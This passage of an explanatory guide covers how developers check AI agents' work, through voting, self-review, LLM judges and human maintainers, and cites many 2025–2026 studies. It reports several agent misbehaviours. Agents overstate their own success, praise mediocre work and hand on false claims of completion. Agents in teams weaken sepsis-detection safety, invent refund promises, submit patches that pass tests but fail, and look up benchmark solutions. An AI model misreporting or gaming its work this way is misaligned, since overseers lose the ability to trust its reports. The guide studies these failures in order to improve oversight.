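| Rule | Refunds accepted | Wrong refunds accepted | Wrong share |
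|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a single trial | 1,000 | 69 | 6.9% |
| Accept if 5 of 5 agree | 778 | 20 | 2.6% |
| Accept if 10 of 10 agree | 607 | 20 | 3.3% |

Requiring agreement removes nearly all the scattered errors but none of the shared ones. With ten trials, the share of accepted refunds that are wrong rises again, because the rule accepts fewer correct refunds but still accepts the same 20 wrong ones. To catch those 20, the shop needs new information, which it could get by asking the customer which item is broken.

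Models repeat the same error across answers often enough to limit how much agreement can show. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further answers to the same question all mean the same thing. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), agreement predicted correctness only weakly in every combination of model and benchmark. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) notes that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only strengthen the wrong majority. With two small models, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on more than half of a set of hard science questions.

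Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that nothing else about the models changed. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers, drawn at random, would match. If *n* answers are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the particular answer *a*, this chance is

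sum over all *a* of *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)).

If three of four wrong answers are the same, it is 6 ÷ 12, or 50%. Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 30% to 49% on one set of mathematics problems and from 59% to 77% on a set of multiple-choice questions.

This did not make voting worse overall, because reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which most answers were wrong, which roughly offset the effect. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers with higher measured confidence. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark reliably beat a plain majority vote.

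Asking different models may not remove shared errors either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

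### Stated confidence and self-review

A developer can also ask the agent how likely its work is to be correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A second agent using the same model then read each patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. This second agent could explore the code but not run the tests.

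| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Some of these failures may be unfair, since OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. But even if every broken task had caused a correct patch to be marked as a failure, the success rates would be about 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the estimates. The low AUROC is a bigger problem for a developer, because it means the estimates hardly separated good patches from bad ones. If an agent were always 40 points too confident, the developer could simply subtract 40.

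Estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better for all three models, though the differences could be due to chance. One possible reason is that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. Confidence often fell while the agents worked, but about as much in successful trials as in failed ones. Overconfidence also appears outside coding. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks.

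When Kaddour and colleagues instead told the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating, the estimates moved somewhat closer to the real success rates. In one task, a patch added a new book identifier to the list of fields that a library website requests from its search engine. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still drop the field and gave it 25%, and the patch did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches equally, so the developer could have achieved the same by lowering the ordinary estimates. The bug-hunting reviews cost about twice as much as the ordinary ones.

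A model can also judge its own work less accurately when it reviews it in the conversation where it produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026), models wrote patches for SWE-bench tasks and rated their correctness. When a patch was presented in a new conversation as material from the user, the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same response. Reviewing in the same conversation raised ratings mainly for incorrect patches. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself.

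A fresh context is not enough by itself, because the reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues had one too and did little better than chance. The tasks in that study were harder, and models may remember some SWE-bench fixes from training, which would make wrong patches easier to recognise. The drop within Khullar and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence than the 0.99.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Reviews in a fresh session found 27% of the errors. A single review in the original session found 28%, and a second review in that session found 23% and raised more false alarms. Overall, the fresh review was reliably better than the second review in the same session, but not reliably better than the single review. The study is small, and Song excluded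 one set of results whose records could not be verified.

Anthropic reports a similar problem with agents that build whole applications. The agents praised their own work even when it was mediocre, so an engineer added a separate agent to evaluate it. At first, the evaluator would find real problems but decide they were minor and approve the work. Its instructions needed several rounds of changes before its grades were reasonable, but this was still much easier than making the building agent critical of its own work. The evaluator also clicked through the running application, which gave it evidence that was not in the builder's report.

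### Second attempts and fresh contexts

When a check suggests that an agent has failed, the developer can let it continue or start again with an empty context. Continuing keeps what the agent has learned about the task, but also its mistakes. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) reports that a model's repeated attempts to fix the same program quickly become less effective, and proposes clearing the conversation at that point.

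*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a case where starting a fresh session helped. GPT-6.1 Sol was rebuilding an existing program and could compare its version with the original. After about eight hours, it passed most of its own checks and had narrowed its work to the colouring of code on screen. Over the next hour, 52 of its 55 comparisons were about colouring, and it passed no more hidden tests. Only one of the 173 tests it was failing involved colouring. Two fresh sessions, starting from the same code, compared many features and passed more tests within half an hour. On two other projects, the original session kept improving, and a fresh one had only a small early lead.

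Other results are less favourable to restarting. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a fresh context changed how coding agents failed but not how often they succeeded, though there were only 20 attempts in each group. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents that continued did better than agents that started again with the same number of tokens. The need for a restart also depends on the model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, so the harness had to restart it with written notes. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and Anthropic removed the restarts.

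An earlier agent's false claim of success can also mislead a fresh agent. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), five leading agents took over unsolved tasks that another agent had submitted as complete. They succeeded much less often than when they started from the original code. Those that failed tended to judge what remained to be done from the inherited work, without checking it against the original request. The fresh sessions that rebuilt the program also inherited code, but they had the original program to compare it with, which may explain why they did better. A developer who hands over unfinished work should therefore include the original request and, if possible, a way to test the result.

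## Language models as judges

Developers often give the transcript to a model judge to check whether the agent followed rules about the conversation, such as getting the customer's agreement before a refund. A judge can grade almost any quality a developer can describe, but developers need to test the judge before relying on it.

### What a judge receives and returns

The judge's prompt usually contains the task, a rubric that lists the criteria for good work, and a record of what the agent did. The record may be the final message, the whole transcript, screenshots or a description of the outcome. If the task has a known solution, the developer can add a reference answer. The judge returns a verdict or a score, usually with a written reason.

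Judges that do the same job can receive quite different records of an agent's work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two judges of web-browsing agents. WebVoyager's judge receives screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the list of its actions. WebJudge receives the actions and a selection of screenshots, but not the final answer, so it can't detect when an agent takes the right actions but reports the wrong price.

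A rubric for the kettle conversation could look like this:

Developers can instruct a judge model to grade each criterion separately as PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and to quote the part of the transcript that supports each grade. The model should use UNKNOWN if the transcript does not settle the question.

1. Agreement: before the refund call, the customer agreed to
   the item, the amount and the payment method.
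2. Accuracy: everything the agent told the customer about the
   refund matches a tool result.
3. Clarity: the agent said how much the customer will get,
   where the money will go and when it should arrive.
4. Promises: the agent offered nothing beyond the shop's policy.
5. Refusals (only if the customer asked for something the policy
   forbids): the agent refused and gave the reason.
```

Anthropic recommends an "unknown" option so that the judge doesn't invent an answer when it lacks information. If the log ends before the payment system's reply, for example, the judge can't grade the second criterion, and the shop can look up the refund instead. The rubric leaves out the identity check and the refund amount because code can test both. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) divides the work the same way. Its software reconstructs the shopping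 cart from the tool results, and a judge grades only what can't be determined from the records.

Models can also write rubrics, but Rosset and colleagues found that they often add requirements the user never stated. When criteria overlap, the agent loses points several times for one mistake. If one model call both writes and applies the rubric, the criteria tend to fit whatever the agent did, so their system writes the rubric from the task alone, before any model reads the transcript. It also marks some criteria as conditional, such as buying ordinary blueberries only if the shop has no organic ones. The researchers estimate that better rubrics produced about half of their judge's improvement in agreement with people.

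### Scores, comparisons and panels

The simplest judge gives the whole conversation one score, say from 1 to 10. A 7 could go to an agent that gave a slightly unclear explanation, or to a very polite one that promised a refund the shop doesn't owe. Grading each criterion separately shows what went wrong, and Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each one. This takes more model calls, and the developer has to decide how to combine the grades. A false promise of a refund, for example, should probably fail the conversation however clear the rest was.

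In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two pieces of work and picks the better one. This suits a developer choosing between two versions of an agent. It doesn't show whether either piece of work is good enough, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to accept a particular refund.

A panel takes the majority verdict of several judges, or of several runs of one judge. Like voting among agents, it helps only if the judges make different mistakes. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested one judge on simulated refund conversations and found that a majority of three runs cost three times as much as a single run, with no measurable gain. The single judge often missed false promises in the agent's reply. In 32 of the panel's 42 misses of this kind, all three runs missed the promise.

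Judges can also use tools. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts passive judges, which use only the material in their prompt, with judges that gather evidence. A judge with tools might query the refund table or open the web page that an agent claims to have edited. Such a judge needs limits because it could change the work it is grading. In *VeriCUA* (2026), the judge sends its questions to a second model, which inspects the live system under instructions not to complete or repair the task.

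### Measuring a judge against human labels

Developers calibrate a judge by having people label a sample of conversations without seeing its verdicts, then comparing the labels with the verdicts. For example, reviewers might label 200 refund conversations and find 20 failures.

| | Reviewers: failure | Reviewers: success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: failure | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Judge: success | 15 | 175 | 190 |
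| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The judge agrees with the reviewers on 180 conversations, so its accuracy is 90%. But it misses 15 of the 20 failures. A program that marked every conversation as a pass would also be 90% accurate.

Two other measures expose the problem. Recall is the share of real failures that the judge flags, here 5 of 20, or 25%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 5 of 10, or 50%. Cohen's kappa summarises the whole table by correcting agreement for chance:

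κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the reviewers gave their labels independently at the same overall rates. The judge labels 5% of conversations as failures and the reviewers label 10%, so *p*ₑ is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86. Kappa is then 0.04 ÷ 0.14, or 0.29. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the code that passes everything gets 0.

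Raw agreement can overstate how well strong models judge, too. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with experts' preferences. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Part of this gap may come from ties, since the agreement figure leaves out pairs that the experts rated equal.

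The 25% recall is also very uncertain because the sample has only 20 failures. Its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 49%. The developer can add known failures to measure recall better, but must then recalculate precision using the real failure rate. Mohammadi's best judge flagged none of 100 faultless conversations, but its true false-alarm rate could still be up to 3.6%. If 5% of real conversations had faults, its precision could be as low as 55%.

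A calibration can also become outdated. When Mohammadi reran another judge with the same model and prompt on newer software, its false alarms on the same 100 conversations fell from 33 to 23, but its recall on several types of fault also fell. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison after changing the model, the prompt or the software that runs them.

### Judges of business agents

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes judges at Meta that grade agents serving merchants' customers. The right answer depends on the merchant's prices and procedures, so the judges receive those along with the conversation. Each judge answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent followed the merchant's procedure, and fixed rules combine the judges' answers.

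Luo and Gao compared the judges with human reviewers and with a combined workflow. In that workflow, the judges and a person label each conversation independently. If they disagree, a second reviewer reads both labels and the judges' reasoning, then decides. The table shows how well each method identified completed tasks, so precision and recall here refer to successes instead of failures.

| Agent | Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
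|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-A | Judge alone | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
| Agent-A | Human alone | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% |
| Agent-A | Combined | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% |
| Agent-B | Judge alone | 55.8% | 68.6% | 75.0% |
| Agent-B | Human alone | 56.1% | 51.4% | 75.0% |
| Agent-B | Combined | 67.6% | 71.4% | 81.7% |

The combined workflow did best on every measure, but Luo and Gao reported no confidence intervals or significance tests. All the Agent-A percentages could have come from a sample as small as 78 conversations. If so, the combined workflow got only five more conversations right than the judge alone. The workflow also adds a second reviewer for disputed cases, so some of the gain may come from the extra person. A comparison with two human reviewers and no judge would help separate the judge's effect from the second reviewer's.

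The same study shows how long a poor judge can go unnoticed. Meta had used one set of judges for over a year, and every measure of the individual components looked acceptable. Luo and Gao then audited the whole system using the net detection rate, which is the share of real failures a judge flags minus the share of good conversations it flags. The judge in the 200-conversation example scores 25% − 3%, or 0.22. On failures that the agent could have avoided, Meta's judges scored −0.022, no better than chance. By the final audit, they had reached 0.55, while the human comparison scored 0.61. Meta had meanwhile changed its guidelines, judges and reviewer training, so the audits can't show which change helped.

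### Position, length and family bias

Many judges make a systematic error in pairwise comparisons: they favour an answer because of its position. To measure this, Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and calculated how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4 and GPT-5.4 at 8.3. Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts each time, yet both strongly favoured one position.

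Other researchers count how often a judge's choice changes when the answers swap places. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports changes in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues found changes in 55.4% of pairs with four older families of open models. These figures aren't comparable with Norman and colleagues' because, in their measure, changes towards the first position cancel out changes towards the second.

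The usual remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and treat a reversed verdict as a tie. Using a rubric doesn't entirely avoid the problem. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing the order within the rubric changed which answer ranked first in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the least biased judge.

Length now seems to matter much less than position. Studies from 2023 reported that judges strongly preferred longer answers, but Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between length and verdict for all 21 models. They tested only one rubric, so judges given other instructions might still favour long answers.

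Judges also tend to favour models from their own family. This is hard to measure fairly, since a Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers simply because they are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how much support each family's answers received from a same-family judge and from the other judges. In all four families, the same-family judge gave 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support. A simpler calculation, which didn't compare judges on the same answers, made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral, mostly because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

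*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that newer commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) were also modestly lenient towards models from their own families. Adding judges from other families doesn't automatically solve the problem, since the result then depends on the mix of judges. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the panel's make-up changed 18.5% of pairwise results compared with a balanced panel. All these biases were measured on written answers, so a developer who judges agent transcripts should repeat the measurements there.

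### Judging web and computer-use agents

An agent that uses a browser or a desktop may produce hundreds of screenshots, and the one that shows its mistake may come early. A judge that receives only the last few will miss it, while one that receives them all may overlook it. Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier to deal with this. It works in five main steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task.
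2. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the best few for each.
3. It grades the criteria using the agent's actions, then again using the screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims.
4. It looks for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.
5. It gives one score for how well the agent worked and a separate verdict on whether the user got what they wanted.

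The last step separates failures that the agent caused from those it couldn't prevent. For example, if an agent finds the right product but can't log in because it has no password, it can get full marks for its work even if the user doesn't get the product.

The table compares the verdicts on the user's goal with human labels. Microsoft's own experts labelled 140 trials, and outside annotators labelled another 106.

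| Judge | Model | False accepts, Microsoft labels | False rejects, Microsoft labels | False accepts, outside labels | False rejects, outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

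Giving the older judges a newer model cut their false accepts but increased their false rejects. With the same model, the Universal Verifier accepted bad work much less often, which suggests the design matters. The outside labels are the fairer test, because the designers had refined their system on the first set. On those labels, the Universal Verifier rejected 31% of successful trials.

Other recent judges of web agents also miss many successes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested conventional model judges on 292 trials labelled by experts. Of the trials the judges accepted, 77% to 89% were real successes, but the judges recognised only 35% to 65% of all successes. Results on one kind of interface may not carry over to another. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on 931 trials of phone agents, and a judge trained on web trials was the least accurate.

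### Evidence and the agent's narrative

Advani found that confident closing messages can mislead judges, so judges might do better with evidence of what happened than with the agent's account of it. Mohammadi tested this on 400 simulated refund conversations, 300 of which contained one deliberate fault. In 200 of those 300, the fault didn't change the agent's reply. For example, the agent might skip the eligibility check but still refund the right amount.

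A judge that received only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on their type. But it flagged the same conversations just as often when the fault was absent, so it wasn't detecting the faults. When the same model received every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 faultless conversations. When it received every step but was asked only about the reply, it missed many of the smaller faults.

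Three other studies compare kinds of evidence. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges the agent's work with or without tools for investigating it. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a model judge with code that reads an application's exact state. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) looked for harm instead of task failure, and compared a judge that read the transcript with one that inspected the system afterwards.

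| Study | Measure | With less direct evidence | With more direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi | Flag rate on faulty conversations minus flag rate on the same ones without the fault | 0.16 (reply only) | 0.83 (every step) |
| Shi and colleagues | F1, which combines precision and recall | 59.0 and 64.5 (no tools, two models) | 72.4 and 77.3 (tools) |
| *OpenComputer* | Human verdicts matched, of 120 | 95 (model judge) | 113 (code) |
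| Setia and colleagues | Confirmed harms found | 60% (transcript) | 78% (final state) |

All four results favour more direct evidence, but they use different measures, so averaging them would be meaningless. *OpenComputer* also replaced the judge with code, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of tools varied widely. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score by 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but only 2 on database tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them.

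The final state can't replace the transcript either. Of the 127 harms in Setia and colleagues' comparison, 33 were caught only by the state judge and 10 only by the transcript judge. Flagging a trial when either judge flagged it caught 86% of the harms, but it also keeps both judges' false alarms. On one benchmark, the state judge raised false alarms on 14 of 86 harmless trials, and the transcript judge on 6. A single judge with both kinds of evidence did no better than the separate judges, apparently because it investigated less. It made about 13 tool calls per trial on that benchmark, compared with 24 for the state judge.

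In Mohammadi's tests, the judge that received every step rarely checked the reply against those steps. It missed most of the invented promises, including a claim, unsupported by the records, to have cancelled a subscription. When a real model ran the support desk, the advantage of seeing the steps disappeared. The judge with every step flagged 6 of the 13 faulty conversations and 4 of the 47 that had passed the automatic checks. The judge with only the reply flagged 11 of the faulty conversations and 18 of those that had passed. The sample is small, and both judges were the same older model as the agent, but tests with deliberate faults may exaggerate the benefit of showing a judge the steps.

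A judge may also collect the right evidence and then ignore it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave judges tools and added a false note that an expert had already reviewed the trial and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, but still marked the trial as failed. In most of their reversals, the Claude judges had reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note. Developers should therefore keep earlier verdicts, including those of human reviewers, out of the judge's prompt.

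### Agents that check one another

Agents in a team can review each other's work as they go. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one manager agent and eight coding agents, all using the same Claude model. In one task, the team wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because reaching 95% meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

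Teams gave up more safety than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

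Srinivasan and colleagues tried review by a separate agent, by another coder and by the manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to put one coder in charge of the finished system's safety, with permission to change any part of it.

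In the transcripts, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, and less likely to fix a harmful result if they found one, which may explain the gap between them. On the sepsis task, differences in how often agents tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of that gap. The link was weaker on the news task, and both results rely on a model's labels for these behaviours.

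The study used only Claude models and tasks with no fully correct solution, so it measures which compromise a team chooses rather than how many coding errors reviewers catch. It still gives developers a reason not to assume that a system works because reviewers approved each part. If several agents rewrote the shop's refund software, one of them should run complete refunds through the finished system and have permission to fix whatever fails.

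## Human review

People often decide whether to accept an agent's work, and developers also use human verdicts to test model judges. A reviewer can notice a problem that no rule or rubric covers. But reviewers disagree and have limited time, so they also sometimes accept failed work and reject correct work.

### What reviewers do and what they need to see

The harness can pause a run so that a person can approve or reject an action, such as a refund. This can stop a wrong payment, but the customer has to wait.

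A person can also accept or reject finished work before anyone uses it. For example, a coding agent submits its patch as a pull request, and a maintainer, a developer responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the main code or ask for changes.

Once actions have taken effect, reviewers can read a sample of transcripts. Suppose the shop's agent makes 5,000 refunds a week, and a reviewer reads the transcripts for 100 of them, chosen at random, and finds 4 wrong refunds. The error rate for the week is probably between 2% and 10%. If it is 4%, the agent made 200 wrong refunds and the reviewer found 4 of them. The sample shows roughly how often the agent fails, but most of the failures stay uncorrected.

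Experts also label transcripts to calibrate other checks. Mistakes in these labels make a judge seem more or less accurate than it is. In Meta's study of business agents, reviewers working alone made many labeling mistakes.

A reviewer's verdict also depends on what they see. If the agent proposes the $65 refund for the toaster, a reviewer who sees only the call and the order record can't detect the mistake, just as the automatic checks couldn't. The reviewer needs to see the customer's message, which mentions a broken kettle. The agent's summary is a poor substitute, since an agent that has confused the two items may write that the customer reported a broken toaster.

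The approval screen should therefore show the customer's words next to the item and amount the agent proposes to refund. If it also showed the result of the identity check and any earlier refunds on the order, the reviewer could catch a skipped check or a second payment. If the customer wrote only that "it" won't heat up, the reviewer needs a way to ask which item is broken.

### Patches that pass tests but fail review

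METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often maintainers would accept patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It recruited two active maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for their own projects, which supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

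The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, much as they normally would, and either accepted it or requested changes. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but METR didn't tell them which, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68%, so a rejection in the study doesn't always mean that a project would refuse the patch. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

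| Comparison | Test score minus maintainer score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All three projects, unadjusted | 34.9 |
| All three projects, adjusted | 24.2 |
| scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 |
| Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 |
| pytest, adjusted | 43.1 |

The first two rows imply that the average model scored about 58% on the tests and 23% with the maintainers, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. METR summarizes this by saying that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed.

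The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The 68% figure comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the large gap for that project may reflect that person's standards.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 such patches from 27 tasks and found only one task where valid work had failed the tests. That sample is too small to rule out the higher rate of unfair tests that OpenAI's audit found, but correcting for the one error hardly changed the results.

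The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection:

- The patch didn't fix the reported problem, or had bugs of its own.
- It fixed the problem but broke other code.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The Decoder emphasised in its report on the study that many of the rejections were for basic functional errors. In those cases the tests had accepted a patch that didn't work, whereas patches rejected for poor quality had failed on something the tests never measured. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also had more patches that passed and still didn't work. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models in that area.

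METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after the maintainer's comments. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the quality problems. The maintainers knew the patches had passed tests, but they lacked the automated checks that their projects normally run on a pull request. METR also asked them to ignore whether a patch included proper tests, which favoured the agents.

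The gap may have grown as models improved. Adjusted maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The difference was only 4.1 points a year when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later work and covers newer models. It describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks and turned their own standards for merging into rubrics. A patch scores zero if it fails any of the criteria classed as blockers. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

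One task asked for a new function that a program would use to print each of its warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output was the same, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Tests of the program's current output would not catch this.

FrontierCode does not replicate METR's study, because code and a model apply the maintainers' criteria and no maintainer decides on each patch. Cognition's product also competes with some of the agents Cognition ranks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a later version also gives a score of zero to any run in which the agent unfairly looked up solutions online, and Cognition has since released version 2.0.

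Maintainers also accept patches that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software faster and measured 30 that maintainers had merged. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the software slower. Of the 28 merged fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so those tests could not show that the fix had worked. Maintainers can rarely tell how fast code will run by reading a patch, so they have to measure it.

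### Agreement between reviewers

Only one maintainer reviewed each patch in METR's study, so the study doesn't measure how often two maintainers would agree. A developer can measure agreement by having two reviewers label the same work independently. For example, both might read the same 100 refund conversations and decide whether the agent in each followed the rule against promising anything beyond the shop's policy.

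| | Reviewer B: pass | Reviewer B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: pass | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Reviewer A: fail | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.86, and the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.88 × 0.86 + 0.12 × 0.14 = 0.774. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (0.86 − 0.774) ÷ (1 − 0.774) = 0.38.

This is much weaker agreement than 86% suggests. At least one reviewer failed 20 of the conversations, but both failed only 6. If failures were more common, the same raw agreement would give a higher kappa. With 43 joint passes, 43 joint failures and the 14 disagreements split evenly, *p*ₑ would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.72. A developer should therefore report the full table along with kappa.

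The 14 disputed conversations are often the most useful part of the exercise. In some, the agent might have said that the money "should arrive tomorrow", which one reviewer counts as a promise and the other doesn't. The shop can then specify in the rubric whether such wording is a promise and have both reviewers label a new sample.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, notes that Cohen's kappa suits only two fixed reviewers who both sort every item into categories. A panel of three or more needs a different statistic, such as Fleiss' kappa. Krippendorff's alpha is more general and also works when some labels are missing or reviewers score on a scale. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for scores that decide whether to deploy a system. These cut-offs are partly conventions, but a value near 0.38 is well below all of them.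 The shop should resolve the disagreements before it calibrates a judge with those labels.

Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and related topics from 2022 to 2026, and 26 of them (47%) gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Another five gave only raw agreement. The 26 include the papers that introduced τ-bench and SWE-bench. Both benchmarks rely on automated grading, and neither paper measured how well that grading agrees with people.

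Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so 47% is not an estimate for the whole field. Five of the 55 papers did no rating of their own, so they had no agreement to report. The count is fairly reliable, because three language models independently classified the same papers and agreed with Caban on which statistic each one reported, with an alpha of 0.834. Caban also judged that only 11 papers used a suitable statistic and explained it properly, but agreement on that question was much lower, with an alpha of 0.536.

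Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, just as an agent can repeat the same wrong answer. Caban warns that this can happen when raters rely on the same distorted input, such as an agent's summary that reports a broken toaster.

### Reviewers' time and attention

Agents can produce work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and ten months later the company had reached it.

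Pull requests increased by a factor of 3.1, but reviewers increased by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company handled the extra work mostly with automated review.

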